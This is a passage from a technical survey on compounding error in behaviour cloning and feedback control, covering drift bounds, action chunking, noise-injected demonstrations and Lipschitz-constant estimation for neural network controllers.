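In imitation learning, Simchowitz and colleagues trace the argument to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. They give a version in which, if the expected cost from any point onwards never exceeds $C$, the extra cost is at most $C$ times the expected number of mismatches on the expert's runs. Taking $C=H$ gives $H^2p$.

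If $n$ demonstrations reduce $p$ to about $1/n$, the extra cost is of order $H^2/n$. Cao and Xie attribute this rate to Ross and colleagues (2011) and Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), and say the latter proved it tight for finite sets of states and actions. They also describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues for learners that maximise the probability of the expert's recorded actions. With a deterministic expert and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the chance that the learner's actions differ from the expert's at any point in a run is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, so the extra cost is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$. The results are compatible because $\log|\Pi|$ can grow in proportion to $H$, for example when the policy can choose a separate action for each state at each step.

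### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a predicted total reward when a model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Its usual proof adds a new error at every step, and over a long run these errors can add up to more than 1, the total probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2024) corrects this by tracking how much the model's distribution still overlaps with the true one.

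For each possible next state, take the smaller of the two probabilities. The sum of these is the overlap. If it is at least $1-p$ for one step from any state, then at least a fraction $1-p$ of the existing overlap survives each step, and the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-p)^t$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward error of at most $\epsilon_R$, the total reward over $H$ steps differs by at most

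$$H-(1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{1-(1-p)^H}{p}.$$

The older bound is $\epsilon_RH + pH(H-1)/2$. Here are both for $p=0.01$ and no reward error:

| Steps | Largest possible difference | Older bound | Bound from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,248 | 401 |

The older bound is nearly as good at 20 steps but vacuous at 500. The new finite-horizon bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the example that Lobel and Parr use to prove their discounted bound tight also attains this one. In that example, one system earns 1 at every step, while the other has a probability $p$ at each step of falling permanently into a state that earns nothing. So even the best possible bound allows most of the reward to be lost over 500 steps when mistakes are permanent.

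The lemma also applies to a controller that makes errors. If its action differs from the intended one with probability at most $p$ at every state, the intended and actual next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-p$. If the reward depends on the action, $\epsilon_R$ can be as large as $p$.

### Why continuous actions break the count

Suppose the learned policy for the pole is $-0.6001x$ instead of $-0.6x$. For tilts of up to 1 degree, the action error is at most 0.0001, but the actions differ at every tilt except zero. The mismatch probability is essentially 1, so counting mismatches is useless here even though the drift is tiny.

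More data does not fix this. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that observes a function with Lipschitz constant 1 at $n$ random points between 0 and 1, without noise. They state that it can learn the function to within about $1/n$, yet the expected mismatch probability is still 1. Between two observed points, the function can take a continuous range of values. The range narrows as the points get closer, but the learner still has to guess the exact value.

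Random actions can make it useful again to count the steps on which two policies act differently. If both policies add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their mean actions differ by $\delta$, some coupling makes their actions exactly equal except with probability about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. For $\delta=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this probability is 0.004 per step. But the noise here is 100 times larger than the difference in mean actions, and it may harm control.

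### Rounding the actions

Many robot policies already round their actions to a finite list so that a network designed for text can predict them as tokens. Cao and Xie study whether this rounding recovers the polynomial count. The learner can match the expert's rounded actions exactly, but the robot executes a rounded action where the expert used the original one, which leaves an error $\varepsilon_q$ that more data cannot remove.

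For an expert whose rounded actions are random, they prove that the extra cost is, with high probability, at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

The first term comes from learning from $n$ demonstrations, and the second comes from rounding. Two assumptions limit the second term. The system must be stable, meaning that under shared noise the effect of an action difference on the state shrinks by a fixed factor $\eta<1$ per step, up to a constant $C$. The policies must also be smooth, meaning that the total variation between their action distributions at two states is at most proportional to the distance between the states. Stability keeps the state gap at order $\varepsilon_q$, and smoothness then keeps the probability of a different action at each step at the same order. With $p$ of order $\varepsilon_q$, the mismatch count gives $H^2\varepsilon_q$.

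The stability assumption is strong because it compares two lists of actions, so it must hold without feedback. The pole's dynamics multiply a tilt by 1.2, so no controller can make the dynamics satisfy this assumption. The smoothness assumption excludes nearly all deterministic experts, because such an expert usually takes slightly different actions in two nearby states, and the total variation between its action distributions is then 1.

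For deterministic experts, Cao and Xie ignore action differences below a threshold $\varepsilon'$. This works if the rounding moves every possible action by at most $\varepsilon_q$, as evenly spaced bins do. If the expert has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, two states at distance $d$ have rounded actions at most $L_\pi d+2\varepsilon_q$ apart, which stays within $\varepsilon'$ for $d\le(\varepsilon'-2\varepsilon_q)/L_\pi$. The $H^2$ term disappears if the state gap never exceeds this distance. With the stability assumption above, their condition for this implies

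$$\eta + C L_\pi < 1,$$

which is the requirement that the composed bound be below 1.

When rounding is the only source of error, the drift bound needs only a closed loop with $L<1$, because evenly spaced bins limit the action error at every state and so the disturbed-run form applies. If the pole's controller rounds its commands to the nearest 0.1, the action error is at most 0.05 and the drift stays below $0.5\times0.05/0.1=0.25$ degrees, even though the pole is unstable without feedback. The main contribution of Cao and Xie's analysis is to include the errors of learning from finite data.

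A learned scheme for rounding actions to bins may have a small average error on the expert's actions but a large error on actions the expert rarely takes. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a Lipschitz expert in which such a scheme loses a constant amount of reward per step, even with unlimited data and an arbitrarily small average error. This happens because the rounded actions take the robot to states where the rounding is poor.

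They also propose a method that does not need the smoothness assumption and reduces the rounding term to order $H\varepsilon_q$. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, runs its policy inside that model from the observed starting state, and sends the resulting list of actions to the real machine. The policy therefore sees only simulated states, which should resemble the expert's. They prove that any method that learns each step's policy only from data up to that step can lose an amount of order $H\varepsilon_q$, so the improvement is close to the best possible. But the machine replays the actions without feedback, so the method depends entirely on stable dynamics.

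## When the drift really grows exponentially

The scalar system that multiplies every gap by 1.05 attains the drift bound, but its closed loop is unstable by design. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can also grow exponentially when the machine is stable both with and without the expert. Exponential growth is therefore not just an artefact of worst-case proofs, even for a stable machine and a competent expert.

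### What the theorem assumes

Stability here means that the effect of any difference between two runs fades. Constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ must exist such that any two runs, with any two lists of actions, satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^t\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert.$$

The machine must satisfy this without any controller, which rules out the pole. It must also do so under the expert's control, where $u_k$ is an extra push added to the expert's action.

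The expert's policy is deterministic and smooth, with bounded slope and curvature. The learner receives $n$ noise-free recordings of the expert, each $H$ steps long. It does not know the dynamics $f$ and cannot interact with the system. It may use any method to learn from the recordings, but it must return what the paper calls a simple policy. The mean action of such a policy is a smooth function of the current state alone, and any randomness around the mean has the same distribution in every state. A smooth deterministic network qualifies, as does one with fixed Gaussian noise added to its output.

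The training error is the root-mean-square action error on the expert's runs, summed over the steps. The execution error is the expected extra cost when the learned policy controls the machine. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1.

Theorem 1 fixes whole numbers $k$ and $s \ge 2$ and sets $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$. It constructs a family of systems with $k+2$ state variables in which some learner always achieves a training error of order $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every learner that returns simple policies, at least one system in the family gives an execution error of at least

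$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^H\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L_{\hat\pi}^2}\Big\},$$

where $L_{\hat\pi}$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy, and $c$ depends only on $k$ and $s$.

More recordings delay the growth only slightly. With $s = k = 2$, $\epsilon_n$ is $1/n$. Ignoring the constants, 10,000 recordings keep the first term below 1 for 188 steps, and ten times as many add 47 steps. The delay grows logarithmically, as it did in the horizon formula for a fixed margin.

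The cap is needed because a learner can avoid the growth by deliberately copying the expert badly, or by returning a policy that bends sharply between the recorded states. A companion theorem shows that the large cost occurs with at least a fixed probability, so it is not due to a few rare runs. Together, the theorems show that every learner of this kind has exponentially growing errors in at least one stable system, though not necessarily in all of them.

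### Two systems that look the same

The proof builds on two linear systems, $x_{t+1} = A_ix_t + u_t$, each with its own expert $u_t = K_ix_t$. For one choice of the paper's parameter, the matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1.25 & 0.375\\ -0.375 & 0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad K_1 = \begin{bmatrix}-1.25 & -0.375\\ 0.375 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

$$A_2 = \begin{bmatrix}-0.9375 & 0.375\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad K_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0.9375 & -0.375\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

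Both systems are stable without control, since their largest eigenvalue moduli are 0.875 and 0.9375. Under its own expert, each has the same closed loop:

$$A_1 + K_1 = A_2 + K_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The expert sets the first coordinate to zero in one step and halves the second, so $L = 0.5$. If a recording starts with the first coordinate at zero, it stays at zero, and the two experts take the same actions in those states. The learner therefore cannot tell the two systems apart from such recordings. If it picks the wrong expert, the size of the first coordinate grows by a factor of about 2.19 at every step.

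A compromise between the two experts does not work either. Any linear policy that reproduces the recorded actions has the form

$$\hat K = \begin{bmatrix}a & -0.375\\ b & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

It multiplies the first coordinate by $1.25 + a$ in system 1 and by $a - 0.9375$ in system 2. System 1 is stable only if $a$ is below $-0.25$, and system 2 only if $a$ is above $-0.0625$. The best compromise, $a \approx -0.156$, still gives growth of about 9% per step in both systems.

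Taking no action would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. At the state $(0,1)$, for example, the expert's action has size 0.375. Copying that action causes the instability. In system 1, the first coordinate would grow by a quarter per step on its own, but its coupling to the second coordinate holds it back. The recorded action cancels this coupling. The expert compensates with a separate correction to the first coordinate, but this correction never appears in the recordings because the first coordinate is always zero there.

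The growth also needs an initial error. In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region, where the expert uses a nonlinear function to bring the state to zero in one step. The learner has only estimated this function from examples, so it misses zero by about $\epsilon_n$ in the first coordinate.

With $L = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and an action error of $\delta^*$ on the recordings, a bound that uses only the expert's constant would limit the drift to $2\delta^*$ forever, while the true drift grows exponentially. As in the earlier pole example, the mistake is to pair the error on the recordings with the expert's constant instead of the learned loop's $\hat L$. Here $\hat L$ is above 1 in at least one of the two systems, even though both are stable without control.

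If the learner knew the dynamics, it could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise them, although the search might take a lot of computation. The lower bound on the error is larger if the machine is unstable without control. For such machines, Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable experts for which the execution error is at least of order $2^H\epsilon_n$, up to a constant cap. This holds for every policy, including randomised policies and those with memory, provided the number of state variables is at least of order $\log H$.

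### When the learned loop is stable

The same paper contains a positive result. Suppose the machine under the *learned* policy satisfies the stability condition with constants $C$ and $\rho$. Then

$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L_{\hat\pi})\times\text{(sum of the average action errors on the expert's runs)}.$$

If the action changes at one step and the learned policy takes over afterwards, the later states move by at most $C$, $C\rho$, $C\rho^2$ and so on per unit of action change, which add up to at most $C/(1-\rho)$. The learned policy also reacts to the changed states, so the result also depends on $L_{\hat\pi}$. Adding up the effects of all the action errors along the expert's run gives the result.

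The constant does not depend on the horizon, but the sum of action errors usually does. For the pole with the learned policy $-0.6x + 0.01$, $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L_{\hat\pi} = 0.6$, so the constant is 26. Over 100 steps the action errors add up to 1, which gives a bound of 26 on the extra cost. The true extra cost is at most about 5.4. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

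Whether the drift really grows exponentially therefore depends on the stability of the learned loop, which the training error does not measure. In a simulation of a slightly milder version of system 1, Simchowitz and colleagues trained several learners on 8,192 recordings and ran them for up to 32 steps. The expert keeps the first coordinate at zero, so the largest value of that coordinate measures the drift. For behaviour cloning, which fits a network directly to the expert's actions, the drift increased during training while the error on held-out recordings decreased.

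Behaviour cloning also drifted more than the other learners. A diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random guess, drifted less. Its drift fell further when it produced blocks of 4 or 8 actions and executed each block without using the state in between. Purely random actions gave larger errors at first, but the stable machine kept these errors from accumulating, and on longer runs they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

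These better policies are not simple in the theorem's sense. That can help in a case like the scalar system $x_{t+1} = \xi\cdot1.05\,x_t + u_t$, where the learner does not know whether $\xi$ is $1$ or $-1$. A smooth policy with slope $k$ at zero multiplies small gaps by $|1.05+k|$ or $|1.05-k|$, depending on $\xi$, and one of these factors is always at least 1.05. But a policy that alternates between $u = -1.05x$ and $u = 1.05x$ uses the right sign within two steps and brings the state to exactly zero. Choosing the sign by a coin toss also works in most runs. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still nonzero, though its error is then nearly 1,700 times the original. For random policies of this more general kind, the paper proves a weaker lower bound, with a cap that shrinks as the number of recordings grows.

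### Executing actions in blocks

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain when blocks of actions prevent exponential growth. They assume that the machine is stable without control, that the policies are Lipschitz, and that the learner has a model of the dynamics and a policy that stabilises that model. The learner plans a block of $\ell$ actions by simulating its policy on the model for $\ell$ steps from the current state.

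Surprisingly, the model does not have to resemble the real machine. Zhang and colleagues prove that the real closed loop is stable if

$$\ell > \frac{\log(\text{a polynomial in } L_\pi \text{ and } C)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

The trajectory error is then at most a constant times the training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. Both errors use squared distances, and the trajectory error is capped at 1 per step.

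The two-system example shows how this works. Suppose the machine is system 1 but the learner's model is system 2, and its policy is $\hat K$ with $a = b = 0$. This policy copies the recorded actions and stabilises the model. Here is what happens to an error in the first coordinate:

| Actions per block | Factor per block | Factor after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 45,000 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 263 |
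| 8 | 1.52 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

During a block, the learner does not react to the growing error, so it does not cancel the coupling that stabilises the machine. A block of 16 actions is long enough for the machine to reduce the error by itself. Blocks of 4 and 8 only slow the growth. The simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues lasted only four blocks of 8, so it is weak evidence about much longer runs.

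The learner has to execute the whole block. If it predicts 16 actions but replans after each one, the first row of the table applies. Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool. They trained networks on 100 recordings and varied both the number of actions predicted and the number executed. Executing somewhat longer blocks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions had a smaller effect. Very long blocks lowered the success rate again.

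The arm in this task receives position commands, which a fast low-level controller tracks, so the system the learner controls is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and executing actions in blocks failed badly there. The pole would behave the same way, since nothing corrects its tilt during a block.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For machines that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. In half of the demonstrations, they add random noise of size $\sigma$ to each action before the machine executes it, but they record the action the expert intended. The recordings therefore include the expert's corrections to the resulting deviations.

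In the two-system example, this removes the ambiguity. If noise pushes the first coordinate to 0.1, the expert for system 1 outputs $-0.125$ in that coordinate and the expert for system 2 outputs about $+0.094$. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues does not apply, because it concerns recordings of the undisturbed expert. Their paper also proves that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the state space.

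Noise does not need to reach every state. Action errors enter the system through the actuators, as the noise does, so the noise mostly explores the directions in which the learner is likely to drift. If the expert's closed loop is stable, the policies and the dynamics are smooth, and $\sigma$ is below a limit set by that smoothness, then

$$\text{trajectory error} \le c\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{(squared action error on the mixed recordings)}.$$

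The horizon enters only as a factor of $H$. Larger noise tightens the bound, up to the permitted limit.

The undisturbed half of the recordings matters too. In a system with many action variables, random noise nearly always has about the same size, so the noisy runs can surround the expert's path without passing along it. A policy could match every noisy recording and still be wrong on the expert's path. For learners trained only on noisy runs, the paper proves that the squared error can be of order $\sigma^4$, however well they fit the data.

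On HalfCheetah, with large enough noise, behaviour cloning matched DAgger, which repeatedly has the expert label the states the learner reaches, and DART, which adapts its noise to the learner's errors. The largest noise changed each of the six commands by about 0.4, on a range from $-1$ to 1. Training on the intended actions still worked at this level, but training on the noisy executed actions failed completely. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure that falls over easily, the noise had to be smaller. Plain noise still gave reliable improvements, and the two iterative methods sometimes did worse. These 300-step experiments measured reward, so they support the method but don't show how fast the drift grew.

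### Do blocks help because they reduce drift?

Robot builders commonly execute actions in blocks, and many say this helps by reducing compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They suspected that blocks help mainly because of how the demonstrations are made. A human expert remembers what has already happened, but most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images. When a policy is copying a pause, for example, two images don't show how long the pause has lasted. Executing a block of actions lets the policy complete the pause without that information.

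They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, which were assembling furniture, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and working in a kitchen. Each policy took two images as input and predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many of these it executed before receiving new images. With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number worked best. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, success was highest at or near one action at a time. On the furniture task, they then added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the script, and an intermediate number became best again.

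Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, blocks of 4 actions were best, as the compounding-error explanation predicts. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data shifted the preference only slightly towards shorter blocks. Three rounds of expert corrections, each adding 40 demonstrations, also had little effect on the best block length, and no noticeable effect for the expert with memory.

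This seems to conflict with the tool-hanging experiment, where blocks helped even though the expert was deterministic and acted on the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The learner had few demonstrations, and the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successful runs may have made the remaining actions depend on history. The small dataset is the more convincing explanation because it matches their result with 100 demonstrations, and because discarding failed runs does not change which action a deterministic expert takes in a given state.

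The results are consistent with the theorems, which show that exponential growth is possible in some systems. But the results also show that a benefit from long blocks is poor evidence of exponential growth. On these tasks, with enough data and a memoryless expert, frequent feedback from the learned policy corrected more errors than it caused. However, the direct tests of compounding error covered only one task and measured success rather than the distance between two runs.

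If missing memory is the main problem, giving the policy more past images should make long blocks unnecessary. On the furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, policies given 12 to 20 images that executed fewer than 4 actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best two-image policy reached 90.6% with blocks of 6 actions.

The pattern was similar on a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. With two images, success rose from 50% with blocks of 2 actions to 75% with blocks of 8. With eight images, the same change lowered it from 90% to 60%. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two best settings overlap (53–89% for the 75% rate and 70–97% for the 90% rate).

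## How loose the bound is for neural network controllers

For a linear policy, the Lipschitz constant is a matrix norm. A neural network's slope changes from state to state, so its exact constant is hard to compute and engineers usually use an upper bound. If that upper bound is a few times too large, the drift bound can be useless even for a controller that works well.

### Bounding a network's constant

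A feedforward network passes its input through several layers. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a fixed vector and applies an activation function to every entry (the last layer often skips this step). Common activation functions, such as tanh and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never increase the gap between two inputs. The fixed vectors cancel when we subtract one output from the other. Only the weight matrices can stretch the gap, which gives

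$$L_\pi \le \lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert\cdots\lVert W_N\rVert.$$

This product takes almost no time to compute, even for a large network. But it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction most. Take a network with two ReLU units between the weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4. However, each matrix doubles some coordinates and divides the rest by four, and the second matrix divides by four exactly the coordinates that the first doubles, so the true constant is 0.5.

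LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes these directions into account. As the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, it relies on the limits on each activation function's slope. For two inputs to the network, let $\Delta z$ be the difference in what enters a unit and $\Delta h$ the difference in what leaves it. If the slope is between 0 and 1, then

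$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results, choosing the multipliers that give the smallest provable Lipschitz constant. Finding them is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices. For a fixed network the problem is convex, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. For the two-unit network, LipSDP gives exactly 0.5.

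*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest polynomial-time method, but one that scales badly to deep and wide networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews its faster successors. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer. Its running time grows linearly with depth, its memory use stays constant, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each of those programs with a formula, which usually gives a looser bound. On the two-unit network, ECLipsE gives 0.5 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.84. EP-LipSDP rewrites the LipSDP problem so that a solver needs much less memory to find the same optimal bound.

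The bounds from these methods can still be loose because the methods describe each unit separately. For example, the network $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ always returns $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound, LipSDP and ECLipsE all give 2. The two units are never active at the same input, but their separate inequalities allow both to respond at once.

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so its Lipschitz constant over a region is the steepest slope among the combinations of active units that occur there. An exact method has to work out which combinations can occur. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) do this with LipMIP, which represents whether each unit is active as 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the steepest slope. The search can take exponential time, but stopping it early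 still gives a valid upper bound.

A fast method for estimating a network's Lipschitz constant with a good guarantee is unlikely to exist. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The exact methods listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), including one from 2025, take exponential time.

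Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, bound the local Lipschitz constant for a single target input. They add conditions specific to ReLUs to the semidefinite program and run a test that can confirm the bound is exact. For networks with hundreds of ReLUs, where the program becomes too large, they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the target input.

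A much simpler approach is to compute the slope at many sampled inputs and take the largest. This gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a drift bound based on it may be false. Software can also return a wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes 2 at $x = 0$. They prove that almost all ReLU networks do not have this problem.

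They also ran several methods on the same small networks. One group distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. The other used synthetic data, with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. The table gives each method's average result as a multiple of the exact constant:

| Method | Guarantee | Digits: result | Digits: time | Synthetic: result | Synthetic: time |
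|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | Lower bound | 0.58 | 0.3 s | 0.67 | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER (extrapolates from sampled slopes) | None | 0.63 | 21 s | 1.28 | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| LipMIP with fractions allowed | Upper bound | 1.39 | 0.2 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | 3.13 | under 1 ms | 10.97 | under 1 ms |

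The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP because it bounds the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, while the exact value covers only a limited region. For the digits, that region extends 0.1 from an image in each pixel. This mismatch probably explains part of LipSDP's larger error there. The estimates also became less accurate as training progressed, so testing a method on an untrained network can make it look more accurate than it will be on a trained one.

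### What a small overestimate does to the drift bound

Suppose the dynamics have $L_x = 1$ and $B = 0.1$, and two methods bound the same policy's Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ by 24 and 3. The composed bound $L_x + BL_\pi$ is then 3.4 with the first estimate and 1.3 with the second. After 50 steps, the growth factors are about $1.6\times10^{26}$ and $1.7\times10^{6}$, so an eightfold difference in the estimates of $L_\pi$ produces a difference of about $10^{20}$ times in the growth factor.

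This happens because $(1 + BL_\pi)^H$ is close to $e^{HBL_\pi}$ when $BL_\pi$ is small, so overestimating $L_\pi$ by some factor multiplies the exponent by the same factor. For example, doubling $L_\pi$ roughly squares $(1 + BL_\pi)^H$.

Suppose the exact policy constant in this example is 3. With the table's average errors on the synthetic networks, LipSDP would give 4.2 and a growth factor of about $9\times10^7$, while the product of norms would give 33 and a growth factor of about $10^{31}$. The largest sampled slope would give 2.0 and a growth factor of 49,000. That factor is 34 times smaller than the one from the exact constant, and it is not guaranteed to bound the true drift.

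The difference is smaller when measured by how long the guarantee lasts. With a margin of 1 and $B\delta = 0.001$, it covers 6 steps for $L = 3.4$ and 21 steps for $L = 1.3$. A growth factor of $10^{26}$ at step 50 therefore means the bound stopped being useful long before that step.

### A network controller with two units

The double integrator from earlier shows how much a better estimate can help. Its policy with commands limited to 1 m/s² is exactly a small ReLU network. With $z = -(x_1 + 1.5x_2)$,

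$$u = \max(0, z+1) - \max(0, z-1) - 1.$$

The product of the layer norms is 3.61, while LipSDP gives the exact constant, 1.80. Here are the resulting drift bounds after 100 steps:

| Constant used | $L$ | Drift bound |
|---|---|---|
| Composed, with the product of norms | 1.412 | $2.4\times10^{14}\,\delta$ |
| Composed, with LipSDP | 1.232 | $4.9\times10^{8}\,\delta$ |
| Closed loop, away from the command limits | 1.0001 | $10\,\delta$ |

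If the policy's commands stay within the limits in both runs, the true drift is at most about $1.12\,\delta$. For action errors of 0.01 m/s², the first bound allows a drift of about 16 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. LipSDP reduces the bound by a factor of almost half a million, but the bound is still useless because it allows a drift of roughly 5,000 km.

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) applies LipSDP to the whole closed loop when the dynamics are linear, so the calculation includes the direction of the feedback. This barely improves the bound over all states for the two-unit controller. The separate inequalities for the two units allow the second to respond while the first does not, which would reverse the feedback, so this method cannot give an $L$ below 1.20.

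They therefore use a local version, which first bounds the inputs that each unit can receive in a given region. Away from the command limits, the first unit is always active and the second never is, so the closed loop is linear there and its constant is 1.0001.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in tests of closed-loop stability. For a network with 20 layers of 100 units, connected to a machine with 10 other signals, a test that includes every layer needs a matrix with 2,010 rows. Replacing the network with a single Lipschitz constant reduces this to 110 rows but discards most of the information about how the network and the machine interact. Their own test retains part of that information and needs 210 rows.

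### Slack that remains with an exact constant

Even with the exact Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the drift bound can be far too large, because it applies the greatest stretching in the region at every step, although a run may encounter it only briefly. Suppose a scalar closed loop multiplies gaps by 1.3 in one part of the region and by 0.9 elsewhere. If both runs spend only the last 5 of 50 steps in the stretching part, the drift can reach about $46B\delta$, but the bound is 1.7 million times $B\delta$. If they spend the first 5 steps there instead, the later steps shrink the gap again and the drift is at most about $10B\delta$.

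The bound also assumes that every action error pushes the runs further apart. In a scalar system, if the errors all have size $B\delta$ but independent random signs, the root-mean-square drift is

$$B\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{L^{2H}-1}{L^2-1}}.$$

If the errors have independent random signs, the root-mean-square drift after 100 steps is $10B\delta$ when $L = 1$, compared with a bound of $100B\delta$. With $L = 1.05$ and $B\delta = 0.01$, the drift is 4.1 and the bound is 26.1. In this second case, the bound is never more than about 6.4 times the drift, even over longer runs, so the drift still grows exponentially with random signs. Independence is also an optimistic assumption for a network controller. The controller's error depends on the state, and consecutive states are usually similar, so the error may keep the same sign for many steps.

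A much larger gap can arise when successive steps stretch different directions, as the layers of the two-unit network with diagonal weights did. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the gap between two runs by

$$\begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

at alternate steps. The constant is $L = 2$, so the bound allows an initial gap to grow by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million, after 20 steps. In fact, every pair of steps halves both coordinates, and only about 0.001 of the gap is left.

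The bound is also loose when a new error enters at every step. If each error moves the state by at most $d$, the drift never exceeds $6d$, but the bound after 20 steps is again about a million times $d$. Treating each pair of steps as a single map gives a tighter bound, because that map has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Changing the norm would not help, because each matrix has an eigenvalue of 2.

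### Comparisons with simulated runs

In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) used a simulated pole on a moving cart to test a bound based on a network's Lipschitz constant. At each step, their method approximates the controller with a polynomial and uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the approximation error. It then computes a set containing every state the cart and pole could reach. They bound the constant by multiplying the layer norms, leaving out ReLU units that stay inactive over the whole input range.

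Their first controller had five layers, with widths of 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the computed bound on its Lipschitz constant was 874.5. They wanted to verify the cart's position after 25 control steps, but the error bound was too large by step 10. They continued the simulations to step 20 to show what the controller did after the computed sets had become unreliable.

They then trained a second network to copy the first while penalising its product of layer norms. This network had three layers of 50 units and a constant of at most 14.7. It controlled the pole about as well, and the computed sets were much tighter. The smaller constant may not explain all of this improvement, because the two networks also have different shapes. The smaller constant also reduces the computation needed to estimate the error, because the method samples the network on a grid whose spacing must shrink as the constant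 grows. With four state variables, a constant 59 times smaller reduces the number of samples for the same precision and region by a factor of about 12 million.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, consider the Lipschitz constant of an entire run, meaning the largest factor by which a gap between two starting states can grow by a given time. They first prove with Grönwall's inequality that this constant is finite. For a control period of length $h$, their bound is

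$$(1 + L_uL_\pi h)\,e^{L_xh},$$

where $L_x$ and $L_u$ are here the Lipschitz constants of the state's velocity with respect to the state and the action. If both are 1, the period is 0.1 seconds and $L_\pi$ is 14.7, the bound is 2.7 for one period and about $8\times10^{10}$ for 25. So a policy constant that worked well in *ReachNN* would still give a useless bound here.

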